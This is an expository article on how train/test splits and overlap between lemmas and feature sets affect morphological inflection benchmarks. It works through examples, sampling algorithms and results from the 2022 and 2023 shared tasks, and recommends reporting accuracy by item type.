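The mix affects systems' rankings as well as their scores, because systems have different strengths. Averaged over the large-training runs of the 2023 experiment, the beam transducer came first with 78.3%, followed by the transformer (78.1%), the greedy transducer (76.2%) and the non-neural baseline (65.8%). By type, the beam transducer tended to lead where the feature set was seen, and the transformer where it was novel. On the overlap-aware test sets, the two tied at 89.8% on seen feature sets, and the transformer led by 43.9% to 37.7% on novel ones. The baseline, last on average, came first in German, English and Spanish when the training set was small and the test set overlap-aware.

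The 2022 shared task has a starker case. Two of its entries were OSU, which combined a transformer with a model based on stored examples, and TüMorph-Main, which used a neural network to predict paths through a finite-state machine. *The Language or the Task Design* lists the following scores for them with large training sets.

| Entry | Both seen | Only the feature set seen | Only the lemma seen | Neither seen | Overall |
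|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSU | 89.6% | 85.3% | 4.8% | 16.8% | 46.7% |
| TüMorph-Main | 78.0% | 76.0% | 34.9% | 48.7% | 57.6% |

TüMorph-Main beats OSU by 11 points overall. On a test set with 95% feature overlap, these accuracies would put OSU ahead by about eight points. The better system therefore depends on whether the user expects to meet novel feature sets, which the overall score doesn't show.

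An overall score also depends partly on chance. Scores varied most for overlap-aware sampling, where the standard deviation across the five seeds was 5.5 points with large training sets, against 1.7 for the other two strategies. The mean of five such draws has a standard error of about 2.5 points (5.5 ÷ √5). If two teams each report a mean over five different draws, a gap of less than about seven points could easily be luck. The top two systems in the overall ranking were 0.25 points apart. Testing both systems on the same five splits helps, because a split that is hard for one system tends to be hard for the others. Training is also partly random. Kodner and colleagues cite work by Liu and Prud'hommeaux on dividing words into meaningful parts, in which a single model's scores varied widely between training runs on the same split.

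### What a report should contain

A useful report gives the overall score along with the number of test items and the accuracy for each type of item. It also gives the mean and spread over several splits.

Item counts matter because percentages based on only a few items are unreliable. In the first results table, accuracy on novel feature sets with uniform sampling and large training sets is 55.6%, compared with 35.5% for overlap-aware sampling. But the English and Spanish test sets contained no such items, so the 55.6% is an average over four languages. One of them is German, with 73.3%, and the German test sets had on average two such items out of 1,000. The comparison therefore doesn't show that uniform sampling helps systems to generalise.

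A rough margin of error for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* items is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). At 24% accuracy on 46 items, the average number of novel feature sets in a frequency-weighted test set with a large training set, the margin is 12 percentage points either way. At 36% on 500 items it is about four. These margins are probably too narrow, because items that share a novel feature set tend to succeed or fail together. Recent benchmarks still have this problem. *MORFES* (2026), a test of Modern Greek inflection, reports that its rarest classes have too few items for a reliable score per class.

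A report should also state how many distinct lemmas and feature sets the training data contain. Payne and Kodner found that the number of lemmas in training affected accuracy on novel lemmas much more than on seen ones.

With those figures in hand, each accuracy can support a definite claim. The middle columns below give the averages for overlap-aware sampling with large training sets:

| Type | Items per 1,000 | Accuracy | What a high accuracy would support |
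|---|---|---|---|
| both seen | 239 | 84.6% | The system can fill gaps in the paradigms of words it has met. |
| only the feature set seen | 260 | 87.6% | The system can apply a familiar inflection to a new word. |
| only the lemma seen | 252 | 33.4% | The system can inflect a familiar word for a feature set it has never met. |
| neither seen | 249 | 37.4% | The system can do the same for a new word. |

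Low accuracy in the last two rows counts against a system only if a learner could work out the form from the training data, so reports should score new combinations of known features separately from feature sets that contain a new feature. Kodner and colleagues acknowledge that following their advice means training every system again for each extra seed, and that a shared task with a deadline might manage only a few seeds.

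### Two tests with only seen parts

Many studies outside the shared tasks report a single held-out score, and the types help in interpreting those scores. In *Analyzing Finnish Inflectional Classes through Discriminative Lexicon and Deep Learning Models*, Nikolaev, Chuang and Baayen (2025) asked whether a model can learn Finnish noun inflection without being told each noun's inflectional class. The model takes a vector representing an inflected word's meaning, predicts which three-letter sequences the word contains, and assembles them into a spelling. They trained it on 49,771 forms and tested it on 5,500 others, choosing test words whose noun, case and number all occurred in the training data.

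In the first step, the predicted letter sequences matched the right word better than any other word for 99.9% of the training forms and 87.2% of the test forms. After the second step, the model produced 62.9% of the test words correctly, a figure more comparable to the exact-match accuracies above.

Practically all of these test items are of the type "both seen". A test item could in principle combine a case and a number that never occur together in training. But even the rarest combination, the plural of the case that means "without", has 76 forms in the data, so a split that puts 90% of the forms in training will almost certainly include some of them. The data cover about 2,000 nouns, with an average of 25 training forms each. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can work out a missing form of a noun it has seen in many other forms, but not that it can inflect a noun that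 has just entered the language, although the study's larger subject is productivity, the readiness of an inflectional class to take in new words.

Orzechowska and Baayen (2026), in *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics*, ran a similar test with a simpler version of the model, on 7,997 forms of 418 Polish lemmas. They held out 400 words whose stems, cases and numbers all appeared in the training data. The model predicted the correct meaning from the form for 98.3% of the held-out words, slightly more than for the training words. It produced the correct form from the meaning for 97.6% of the training words but only 77.8% of the held-out ones. To check its candidate spellings during production, the model converts them back into meanings. When the component that does this had not been trained on the held-out words either, accuracy on those words was 76.0%.

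They also sorted the production errors, which are the study's most informative results about composition. In 46 cases the model produced a form of the right lexeme with one or two features wrong, most often aspect (whether the verb presents an action as completed) or case. In 15 it correctly inflected the wrong lexeme, such as "they diminished" for "they increased". Only 19 outputs were not Polish words. So when the model failed, it usually still joined a real stem to a real ending.

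The 77.8% is harder to interpret than the Finnish score. Polish verb forms combine person, number, tense, aspect and sometimes gender, and a held-out form can have familiar values for all of these in a combination that never occurred in training. Orzechowska and Baayen's condition on the held-out words applies to each feature separately, so the test can include new combinations of features as well as new pairings. If the score mixes the two, it could conceal a large gap between them. A count of each would show whether it does. With 400 items, the score also has a margin of error of about four points.

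Checks on lemmas and feature sets would miss another kind of overlap. The meaning vectors in both studies come from fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from the letter sequences in its spelling. The input for a held-out form may therefore contain information about the spelling that the model has to produce. Orzechowska and Baayen acknowledge the objection that such vectors absorb some morphology, and also report results for a second kind of vector, built by treating words as indivisible.

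### The case for natural frequencies

People meet a novel feature set much less often than every second word. Someone who wants to know how a system will perform on ordinary text could reasonably object that an overlap-aware test set exaggerates a rare problem, and that a realistic test should mirror natural frequencies. Nikolaev and colleagues go further and conclude that, for adult speakers, accuracy on the training data is probably more realistic than accuracy on held-out data. They estimate the chance that the next word in their data will be a new form by dividing the number of forms that occur exactly once by the total number of words, which gives 0.0005, or one word in 2,000.

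Kodner and colleagues accept part of this. They recommend frequency-weighted sampling when the aim is a realistic distribution, and overlap-aware sampling when the aim is to study generalisation. A test with natural frequencies estimates how often a system will be wrong in a particular kind of use, and a system that fails on every novel feature set may be adequate for that use. But such a test is a poor way to find out whether the system can produce forms absent from its training data, because hardly any of the test items require this.

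There is also more than one way to define a "natural" test. One of the Finnish comprehension models recognised 76.0% of the distinct forms it was trained on, but 95.8% when each form is weighted by how often people use it. The frequency-weighted test sets in *Morphological Inflection* also differ from ordinary text, because the sampler drew the training data first, which used up many of the most common forms, and no test item could repeat a training triple. The median English training form occurred 362 times in the corpus, and the median test form 67 times. In running text, the system could simply look up many of the words. The estimate of one word in 2,000 comes from frequent nouns in a corpus of millions of words, which is very different from a child's experience or from a language with a few hundred recorded forms. Such languages often have too little text to count frequencies at all.

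Feature overlap also changes with the size of the training set. For Swahili, frequency-weighted sampling gave an overlap of 67% with the small training set and 79% with the large one, so an overall score measured at one size would be misleading at the other. Accuracies by type are easier to carry over, because a user can reweight them for a different mix of items. With the overlap-aware accuracies of 86.2% and 35.5%, a user who expects four in five items to have a seen feature set can predict an overall score of about 76%. The prediction depends on how well the test words match the words in use, since the uniform samples gave quite different accuracies for both groups.

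This calculation needs an accuracy for each type, measured on enough items to be reliable, but natural sampling often yields too few. For example, the frequency-weighted English test sets contained no novel feature sets with either training set size.

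## How to build a split that controls overlap

Before drawing any data, researchers have to decide which lemmas and feature sets the training set may contain, so that they get enough test items of every type. Work on inflection has used six main ways of drawing training and test sets, and only some of them involve this decision.

A small example makes the methods easier to compare. It uses the regular English verbs *ask*, *call*, *help*, *jump*, *play* and *walk*, each with the five cells of the English paradigm, which makes 30 triples. Each method must choose 12 triples for training and eight for the test set, leaving ten unused. There is no development set.

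### Drawing triples by chance or by frequency

The random split ignores lemmas and feature sets. A program shuffles the 30 triples, takes the first 12 for training and the next eight for testing. A typical result looks like this, with the type of each test item in its cell:

| Verb | Infinitive | Third person | *-ing* form | Past | Past participle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | train | both seen | – | train | – |
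| call | – | train | train | both seen | train |
| help | only feature set | – | – | – | – |
| jump | train | – | both seen | train | both seen |
| play | both seen | train | train | – | train |
| walk | – | train | both seen | both seen | train |

Training includes both the lemma and the feature set of seven of the eight items. *Help* happens to have no training triple, so training includes only the feature set of its infinitive. Averaged over all possible draws, both parts are seen for 6.8 items, only the feature set for 0.8, only the lemma for 0.4, and neither for 0.02.

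A frequency-weighted split samples each triple with probability proportional to how often its form occurs in running text, so it needs a corpus that can be matched to the database. For Turkish and Swahili, Kodner and colleagues matched forms to plain Wikipedia text by spelling. If one spelling filled several paradigm cells, they divided its count equally among them. Most of the database drops out because forms that never occur in the corpus have a weight of zero. In Turkish, 24,332 of 570,420 triples remained, and in Spanish, 11,337 of 1,286,348. The number of feature sets fell from 883 to 242 in Turkish and from 11 to 6 in English.

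The smaller pool also makes repeated draws more alike. Two Turkish training sets of 1,600 triples, drawn with different random seeds, shared about 700 triples under frequency weighting and about three under uniform sampling. Similar scores across five weighted draws are therefore weaker evidence of a stable result than similar scores across five uniform draws.

Weighting by frequency produces a mixture of types, but researchers don't choose the proportions. Kodner and colleagues counted the feature overlap in the 2018 shared task, which sampled its data by frequency in Wikipedia. In the condition with the least training data, overlap ranged from 5.6% for Basque to 100% for English. It was 39.6% for Turkish and 71% for Azeri, although the two languages are closely related and have very similar paradigms.

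### Withholding whole words

The lemma split assigns whole paradigms, instead of single triples, to training or test. In the example, a program could assign *ask*, *call*, *jump* and *walk* to training, draw 12 of their 20 triples, and draw the eight test items from the ten triples of *help* and *play*. Every test lemma is then novel. All eight test items have feature sets seen in training unless the 12 training triples miss a cell, which happens for any given cell in 1.4% of draws.

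The first version of the lemma split re-divided the 2020 shared-task data, with 70% of the paradigms for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing. Because paradigms differ in size, 70% of the paradigms may not contain 70% of the triples. Payne and Kodner note that the training sets were on average 3.5% smaller than in the random split, but that the one for Ludic, a Finnic language, was 47.3% smaller.

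The 2023 shared task avoided this problem by fixing the number of triples. Goldman and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Sample 500 paradigms from the database, or more if 500 are too small to supply the data.
2. Give 80% of them to training and divide the rest between development and test.
3. Sample 10,000 triples from the training paradigms, and 1,000 each from the development and test paradigms.

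Sixteen languages needed only the 500 paradigms. Danish needed 2,000, and English and two Arabic dialects needed 3,000 each.

If the organisers halved the remainder in the second step, the test items for those 16 languages come from only 50 lemmas, about 20 per lemma. A system that gets a verb's stem wrong may get many of its 20 forms wrong. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error would be about two points if all 1,000 items were independent, and about eight if the system got each lemma's items either all right or all wrong. The true margin lies between these, so small gaps on these languages are weak evidence that one system is better than another.

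A lemma split also leaves the feature overlap to chance. The Swahili verb has more than 14,000 cells in the 2023 data, so 10,000 training triples average about 0.7 per cell. By the formula 1 − e^(−m), about half of the test items for Swahili verbs would have a novel feature set as well as a novel lemma, though the best systems still scored 96.6% on Swahili. Almost no English test items would have a novel feature set, so the same method produces quite different tasks in the two languages.

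Kodner and colleagues object that a test set with only novel lemmas gives no way to compare them with seen ones. A low score could mean that novel lemmas are hard for the system, or that the language is hard for it in general.

### Withholding feature sets

Kodner and colleagues wanted a mixture of types for the 2022 shared task, and UniMorph has no frequencies with which to imitate natural text. They controlled the feature sets directly:

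1. Divide the language's feature sets at random into an allowed group and a held-out group.
2. Draw the large training set from triples whose feature set is allowed. If there are too few, move feature sets into the allowed group until there are enough.
3. Draw the small training set from the large one.
4. Draw half of the test set from the remaining triples with allowed feature sets, and the other half from triples with held-out ones.
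5. Draw the development set in the same way from what is left.

Suppose that the program allows the third person, the *-ing* form and the past in the example. These cells have 18 triples, enough for the 12 training triples and half of the test set:

| Verb | Infinitive | Third person | *-ing* form | Past | Past participle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | only lemma | train | train | both seen | – |
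| call | – | train | both seen | train | only lemma |
| help | – | – | train | train | – |
| jump | only lemma | both seen | train | train | – |
| play | – | train | – | train | only lemma |
| walk | – | train | train | both seen | – |

Four items have both parts seen and four have only the lemma seen. No lemma is novel, because 12 triples from six verbs will usually include every verb.

The second step can leave no triples with seen feature sets for the test. If the program had allowed only two feature sets, it would have used all 12 of their triples for training and gone ahead with none left for the test. Something like this probably happened with the smaller collections in 2022. Only 3 of the 1,743 Evenki test items have a feature set from the large training set. For Middle Low German, which had only a small training set, 42 of the 358 test items have a seen feature set.

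With the large training set, the counts for some of the other languages are these:

| Language | Both seen | Only the lemma seen | Only the feature set seen | Neither seen | Feature overlap | Lemma overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Turkish | 874 | 869 | 126 | 131 | 50% | 87% |
| Arabic | 549 | 529 | 447 | 470 | 50% | 54% |
| Hungarian | 308 | 315 | 692 | 685 | 50% | 31% |
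| Slovak | 56 | 47 | 944 | 953 | 50% | 5% |

(Anyone who looks up the original counts should know that the two middle headings for the large training sets appear to have changed places. Hungarian has 308, 315, 692 and 685 items in the printed order. Only 308 and 692 add up to the 1,000 items with allowed feature sets that the method prescribes, so the third figure must be the items with only the feature set seen.)

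Controlling feature overlap does not also control lemma overlap, which ranges from 5% to 100% across languages, depending mainly on how many lemmas in the database the 7,000 training triples are drawn from. Kodner and colleagues write that controlling feature overlap also gives a good mixture of seen and novel lemmas, which is true of Arabic. The Slovak data, however, come from very large inflectional dictionaries, so few lemmas appear twice.

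Kodner and colleagues' 2023 sampler for *Morphological Inflection* applies the same principle with a cap. It brings the share of test items whose feature set appears in training as close to 50% as possible without exceeding it. The cap itself doesn't require frequencies, so the method also suits languages with little text.

The four types of test item were almost equally common on average, but individual languages were less balanced. Items with both parts seen made up 7% of the English test sets and 28% of the Spanish ones, because the cap does not apply to lemmas. English also had only six feature sets to divide between training and test, so each split tested only a few of them.

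### Fixing the share of seen lemmas

Payne and Kodner wanted to measure the effect of a novel lemma without training each system twice. Their algorithm draws a single training set and takes half of the test items from lemmas that were available for training:

1. Choose half of the lemmas at random and put all their triples in a pool.
2. If the pool is smaller than the training set, the fine-tuning set and half of the test set together, add one lemma at a time until it is large enough.
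3. Draw the training set, the fine-tuning set and half of the test set from the pool.
4. Draw the other half of the test set from the lemmas outside the pool.

In the example, three verbs supply 15 triples, but the program needs 12 for training and four for the test. It therefore adds a fourth verb. With *ask*, *help*, *play* and *walk* in the pool, one outcome is:

| Verb | Infinitive | Third person | *-ing* form | Past | Past participle |
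|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | train | train | – | train | both seen |
| call | – | only feature set | – | only feature set | – |
| help | train | both seen | train | – | train |
| jump | only feature set | – | – | – | only feature set |
| play | both seen | – | train | train | train |
| walk | – | train | train | train | both seen |

Four items have both parts seen and four have only the feature set seen. With 7,000 triples for training, 1,000 for fine-tuning and 2,000 for testing, the pool must contain at least 9,000 triples and the remaining lemmas must have at least 1,000. Payne and Kodner therefore kept only languages with 10,000 triples or more.

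They aimed for exactly half of the test items to have a lemma seen in training, but none of the published steps checks that a lemma from the pool has reached the training set. Suppose the pool has 60,000 triples and 7,000 of them go to training. If a verb has five forms and one is in the test set, the chance that another is in training is only 39%. The risk that a lemma is missing from training is greatest for large collections with small paradigms, such as English. Payne and Kodner also tried starting with one lemma and adding more until the pool was just large enough, which nearly removes the risk, and got similar results. The missing check may therefore have done little harm, but anyone who reuses the algorithm should sort the finished test set with the two membership checks and not assume that a lemma in the pool is also in training.

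### Why the four types are not free to choose

The four shares must add up to 100%, so at most three of them can vary independently. Let *p* be the lemma overlap, *q* the feature overlap and *b* the share of items with both parts seen. Then

- only the lemma seen = p − b
- only the feature set seen = q − b
- neither seen = 1 − p − q + b

None of these can be negative, so *b* must be at least *p* + *q* − 1 and no larger than the smaller of *p* and *q*. If both overlaps are 50%, *b* can be anything from 0 to 50%. When *b* is 0, half of the items have only a seen lemma and the other half have only a seen feature set. When *b* is 50%, half of the items have both parts seen and half have neither. The two overlaps alone don't distinguish these test sets.

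If lemmas are chosen independently of feature sets, *b* will be close to p × q. In the Hungarian data above, p × q is 15.6% and *b* is 15.4%.

High overlap in either lemmas or feature sets limits what a split can test. In Payne and Kodner's splits, feature overlap rose to an average of 99.5%, because 7,000 triples from complete paradigms cover nearly every feature set in the languages they chose. Only about ten of the 2,000 test items had a novel feature set, however the algorithm split the lemmas. This suited their aim of studying lemmas alone, but ten items are too few to show whether a novel lemma matters more when the feature set is also novel. They leave that question to later work.

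A split for that question would have to withhold both lemmas and feature sets, which uses up many triples. In the example, training could use only four verbs and four cells. These form 16 triples, of which 12 are for training and two are test items with both parts seen. The four allowed verbs in the withheld cell supply two items with only the lemma seen, and the two withheld verbs in the allowed cells supply two with only the feature set seen. The two withheld verbs in the withheld cell supply the only two possible items with neither part seen. Each type then has two items, but all four items with a novel feature set test the same cell.

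If a designer withholds a fraction *u* of the lemmas and a fraction *v* of the feature sets, (1 − u)(1 − v) of the table is left for training. Withholding half of each leaves a quarter, which is enough in a large database but often too little for a language with a few hundred recorded forms.

Allowing fewer cells reduces the number of available triples. If the designer keeps the training set at its old size, it also gives each seen feature set more training triples. In the example, each has four when three cells are allowed, compared with an average of 2.4 when all five are. A comparison with a random split would therefore mix the benefit of this extra training with the drop in performance caused by novelty.

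### Changing the test set, or the training set too

There are two ways to measure how much novelty lowers a system's accuracy. One is to train the system once and compare its accuracy on seen and novel items within a single test set, as the 2022, 2023 and 2025 methods allow. The other is to train it twice, once on a random split and once on a lemma split, and compare the two scores.

In the second design, the training data change along with the test items, so the difference in scores has two possible causes. Payne and Kodner argue that this affected the first study of the lemma split, whose training sets had nearly 30% fewer lemmas than those of the random split. That study reported an average drop of 30 points, while Payne and Kodner found a drop of 11 points using a single training set.

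Even when the model is trained only once, the held-out cells may be harder than the seen ones for reasons unrelated to novelty. If the program happens to withhold the English past tense, which has many irregular forms, and allows the *-ing* form, the novel items would probably be harder anyway. Repeating the draw with a new division each time lets every feature set appear on both sides, so the effect should average out over enough draws, though it may not with only six feature sets and five seeds.

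A third design would keep the test items and change only the training data. One could train one copy of a system on other forms of *walk* and a second copy on forms of a different verb, with the same number of triples and lemmas for both, and then test both on *walked*. The difference in their results would measure how much it helps to have seen other forms of the word. None of the six methods does this. The 2022 task came closest, with one test set for a small and a large training set, but the amount of data changed as well.

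The choice of method depends on the question a study asks:

| Method | What it fixes | What it leaves to vary | Data it needs | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random over triples | sizes only | feature overlap, usually near 100% with a large training set; lemma overlap, high if most of the collection goes to training and low if the training set is a small sample of it | any list of triples | How well does the system do on other triples from the same collection? |
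| Frequency-weighted | sizes, with a preference for common forms | both overlaps | a corpus that matches the database | How well does it do on less common forms after learning the commonest? |
| Lemma split | lemma overlap at 0% | feature overlap | many whole paradigms | How well does it inflect new words? |
| Held-out feature sets (2022) | feature overlap near 50% | lemma overlap, from 5% to 100% | enough triples left over after training | How much worse is it on feature sets it has never met? |
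| Capped feature overlap (2023) | feature overlap at 50% or just below | lemma overlap | as above; corpus counts are optional | The same, with several draws to show the spread |
| Half from seen lemmas (2025) | one training set, lemma overlap near 50% | feature overlap, 99.5% in practice | at least 10,000 triples at the sizes used | How much worse is the same trained system on new words? |

### Random splits against hard ones

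Researchers across natural language processing have argued about whether test sets should be random or deliberately hard. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) defended random splits, but against the standard split rather than deliberately hard ones. A standard split is one fixed division of a data set that every research group reuses, and they suspected that researchers had tuned their systems to its peculiarities.

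"We Need to Talk about Standard Splits" (Gorman and Bedrick, 2019) compared six programs that label each word in a text with its part of speech, all of which had claimed the best result when published. On the standard split of a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, the ranking matched the original publications, and every difference was statistically significant. The paper then repeated the comparison on 20 random splits, correcting for the number of tests. Most of the ranking held. But the Stanford tagger, which ranked above LAPOS on the standard split, was significantly better than LAPOS in only one of the 20 random splits. On a re-annotated version of the articles it was significantly better in none, and LAPOS scored higher in 14.

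Gorman and Bedrick also found slightly higher scores on the random splits, and they suggest that this comes from shuffling individual sentences. In the standard split, the word *asbestos* occurs 15 times in one training article and once in the test set, and such uneven counts are much less likely after a shuffle. Shuffling spreads each article's vocabulary across the training and test sets, which, in the terms used for inflection, raises the overlap of parts.

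Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that users care about performance on new text, and that random splits overestimate it. They compared several kinds of test set on seven tasks. For the "heuristic" split, they put the longest tenth of the sentences in the test set. For the "adversarial" split, they picked a sentence at random and put its nearest neighbours in the test set, to make it approximately as different as possible from the training data. They checked the estimates against new samples of the same kind of text, such as articles from another newspaper or tweets from the following day.

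Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks. A classifier that had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, 71% fewer on adversarial splits and 45% fewer on the new samples. Random splits could also rank systems in the wrong order. Removing a part-of-speech tagger's last layer, which scores whole sequences of labels, lowered performance from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it slightly, from 0.927 to 0.930, on the new sample.

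Hard splits did not reliably predict performance on new data either. The adversarial split overestimated it on four tasks and underestimated it on the other three. In emoji prediction, the classifier scored below random guessing on this split but above it on the new tweets. Søgaard and colleagues therefore recommend several independent test sets where researchers can collect them, and several biased splits only where they cannot.

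The two sides partly answer different questions. Gorman and Bedrick ask whether one system really beats another on a given body of text, and a single split, fixed or not, is poor evidence for that. Szymański and Gorman (2020) extended this work with a statistical model that uses repeated splits of several data sets to estimate how likely one system is to beat or practically equal another. Søgaard and colleagues reply that such estimates hold only if the data sets represent the text that users will have, and their results give reason to doubt that they do.

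For inflection, Søgaard and colleagues are right that a random split inflates systems' scores, and the overlap counts explain much of why. But a split that simply maximises the distance between training and test data changes many properties at once, so it would not show why a score fell. Withholding feature sets from training changes one named property, and the other half of the test set serves as a comparison. Scores on overlap-aware splits vary more from one draw to the next, so Gorman and Bedrick's advice to repeat the draw matters more here.

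## Novel feature sets

The 2018 shared task first drew attention to feature sets, because the best Turkish scores stayed just below the feature overlap. Azeri, which is closely related to Turkish and partly mutually intelligible with it, looked much easier. With the smallest training set, the best score was 65% for Azeri and 39.5% for Turkish, but feature overlap was also higher for Azeri, at 71% against 39.6%. Kodner and colleagues suspected that the two test sets differed more than the two languages did, and that the 2018 systems could not generalise to new feature sets.

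The figures for the other languages rule out that second idea as a general claim. A system that scores above the feature overlap must have got some novel feature sets right, and the least it can have got right is

minimum accuracy on novel feature sets = (accuracy − feature overlap) ÷ (1 − feature overlap).

With the smallest training sets, the best system scored higher than the overlap in 17 of 104 languages. In Quechua it scored 70.2% with an overlap of 21.4%, so it answered at least 62% of the items with novel feature sets correctly. The minimum is 64% for Hindi and 54% for Swahili. Kodner and colleagues describe most of the 17 languages as agglutinative, as one would expect if the systems were combining known affixes, but Hindi, Urdu, Portuguese and Serbo-Croatian are also among them. In the other 87 languages, the overall score doesn't show whether the system answered any items with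 novel feature sets correctly.

### The 2022 results

The 2022 shared task was designed to separate the two. It covered 33 languages from 11 families, all with a small training set and 20 of them with a large one as well. Six systems entered:

- UBC and TüMorph-Main adapted the character-level transformer.
- OSU gave a transformer an example to imitate.
- CLUZH was the neural transducer that the 2023 sampling experiment later reused.
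- Flexica learned letter-replacement patterns without a neural network.
- TüMorph-FST was a set of hand-written rules for just three languages.

The organisers added a plain transformer and a non-neural program as baselines.

With large training sets, the results were as follows. The gap is the accuracy on seen feature sets minus the accuracy on novel ones.

| System | Both seen | Only the feature set seen | Only the lemma seen | Neither seen | Gap (points) | Overall |
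|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 89.5% | 85.1% | 50.6% | 66.2% | 32 | 71.3% |
| CLUZH | 91.0% | 87.2% | 41.4% | 60.3% | 42 | 67.9% |
| Transformer baseline | 80.5% | 77.6% | 42.2% | 55.6% | 33 | 62.4% |
| TüMorph-Main | 78.0% | 76.0% | 34.9% | 48.7% | 38 | 57.6% |
| OSU | 89.6% | 85.3% | 4.8% | 16.8% | 79 | 46.7% |
| Flexica | 66.8% | 73.0% | 5.0% | 21.3% | 58 | 38.2% |
| Non-neural baseline | 67.4% | 72.3% | 4.8% | 16.8% | 60 | 37.6% |

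Every system lost at least 32 points on novel feature sets. The gaps were similar with the small training sets, at 32 points for UBC and 38 for CLUZH. Novel lemmas lowered scores far less, and the systems that did well on seen feature sets did well whether or not the lemma had appeared in training.

OSU's 79 points result from its design. For each test item, it looks for a training word that already fills the target cell and shows the transformer how that word changes. To inflect *walk* for the past tense, it might use *jump* and *jumped*. If no training word fills the cell, OSU returns the lemma unchanged, which is right only when the answer is identical to the lemma. The non-neural baseline also falls back on the lemma, so it scores exactly the same on novel feature sets, 4.8% and 16.8%. Flexica barely rises above this floor, so copying the lemma would be enough to get most of its correct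 answers on novel feature sets.

UBC beat CLUZH by 3.4 points overall, although CLUZH was more accurate on seen feature sets (89.8% to 88.1%). UBC had a larger lead on novel feature sets (55.9% to 47.9%), which made up about half of the test set. With these accuracies, CLUZH would come first on any test set with a feature overlap above about 83%, and random splits with large training sets usually have an overlap that high.

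Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Morphological Inflection Systems to Unseen Lemmas*, designed UBC to handle new words. They modified the character-level transformer to also encode each letter's position from the end of the word, which helps with suffixes. During training, the model sometimes has to continue from its own output instead of the correct letters. It also trains on extra examples made by replacing a real stem with random letters and keeping the feature set, so these examples add new words but no new feature sets.

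The plain transformer baseline was ten points behind CLUZH on seen feature sets but only one point behind on novel ones. UBC's additions raised scores on all four types by similar amounts, between seven and eleven points, so UBC's relative strength on novel feature sets probably came from the transformer itself. One possible reason is that CLUZH adds the vectors for the individual features into one, whereas a transformer can attend to each feature separately as it writes each letter. None of the 2022 entries tested this explanation.

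### Why two novel parts looked easier than one

In the table, systems did better when neither the lemma nor the feature set had been seen in training than when only the lemma had, by 16 points for UBC and 19 for CLUZH. Kodner and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that their splitting method might be responsible, because it balanced feature overlap but not lemma overlap.

The per-language results bear this out. Kodner and colleagues label the figures macro-averages, which would give each language equal weight, but the per-language results reproduce them only if each test item has equal weight. Languages differ enormously in how many items of each type they supply:

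| Language | Items with only the lemma seen | UBC's accuracy on them | Items with neither seen | UBC's accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 1,000 | 1.4% | 0 | – |
| Khalkha Mongolian | 985 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| Polish | 70 | 87.1% | 930 | 86.1% |
| Slovak | 47 | 95.7% | 953 | 92.4% |
| All 20 languages | 13,627 | 50.6% | 7,073 | 66.2% |

Hebrew and Mongolian, where UBC failed on nearly every novel feature set, weigh heavily on one pooled average and hardly at all on the other. Polish and Slovak mainly affect the other. With the 19 languages that have both types weighted equally, UBC scores 58.6% when only the lemma is seen and 57.7% when neither the lemma nor the feature set is. CLUZH scores 49.1% and 48.1%. The puzzling gap between the averages is therefore almost entirely an effect of pooling.

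A few languages do show it, though. In Ludic, UBC scored 39.1% on items with only the lemma seen and 56.9% on items with neither the lemma nor the feature set seen. This is probably because the answer is identical to the lemma in 97.1% of the items with neither seen, but in only 51.5% of those with only the lemma seen. A system that always returned the lemma would have beaten UBC on both groups. With the small training sets, such a system would score 76.0% on items with neither seen and 18.0% on items with only the lemma seen in Braj, and 78.6% and 4.7% in Magahi. Both are languages of northern India.

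If a dataset contains only one form of a word, and that form is in the test set, the word's lemma cannot also be in training. Words with a single recorded form will often be recorded in their dictionary form. The "neither seen" category, where both the lemma and the feature set are new, can therefore pick out words that barely inflect. Before treating these items as the hardest, it's worth checking how well copying the lemma would score.

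### Whether the test is fair

A system can fail on a novel feature set because it cannot combine known parts, or because there are no known parts to combine. The second case is common in fusional languages. The Spanish ending *-ste*, for example, marks person, number and tense together. A low score in such cases is weak evidence about the system.

Turkish should be different, because a learner can join the plural and dative suffixes it already knows, as in *guakamolelere*. The learner also has to know that the vowels in Turkish suffixes change to match the word, so that the dative plural of *balta* ("axe") is *baltalara*. But it would learn that from any other plural or dative.

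The Turkish errors show that systems could fail either to choose the right suffix or to give it the right vowel. Flexica wrote *dokumalisin* instead of *dokumalısın*, using the right suffixes with the wrong vowel. With the small training set, CLUZH gave *balta* the ablative ending *-dan* ("from") where the feature set specified the genitive, so it had not connected the feature with its suffix.

Kodner and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 14 languages they consider primarily agglutinative, where the gap should shrink if unfairness explained it. The gap did not shrink, and with large training sets it grew from 32 to 39 points for UBC and from 42 to 50 for CLUZH. Kodner and colleagues concluded that generalising to novel feature sets is a real weakness of nearly all the systems.

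That average hides differences between languages. For each language, the table below combines UBC's published results by type into one accuracy for seen feature sets and one for novel feature sets, again with large training sets. The first four languages are on the agglutinative list.

| Language | Seen feature sets | Novel feature sets |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 97.7% | 90.6% |
| Hungarian | 92.2% | 57.6% |
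| Korean | 74.8% | 35.1% |
| Khalkha Mongolian | 92.2% | 0% |
| Slovak | 95.3% | 92.6% |
| Polish | 95.7% | 86.2% |
| Arabic | 70.4% | 64.1% |
| Hebrew | 86.5% | 1.4% |

UBC did not struggle with unseen feature sets in Turkish, although Kodner and colleagues write that all systems did. Its gap there was seven points, and about the same with 700 training triples, so one system had more or less solved the guacamole problem in 2022.

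In Mongolian, by contrast, every system scored about zero on novel feature sets. Kodner and colleagues did not find this surprising, because nearly every Mongolian suffix expresses only one feature. The ending *-iin*, for example, marks only the genitive. If the genitive occurs in just one feature set and the split withholds that set, *-iin* never appears in training. The test item then has a new feature, not a new bundle of known ones, so no learner could answer it.

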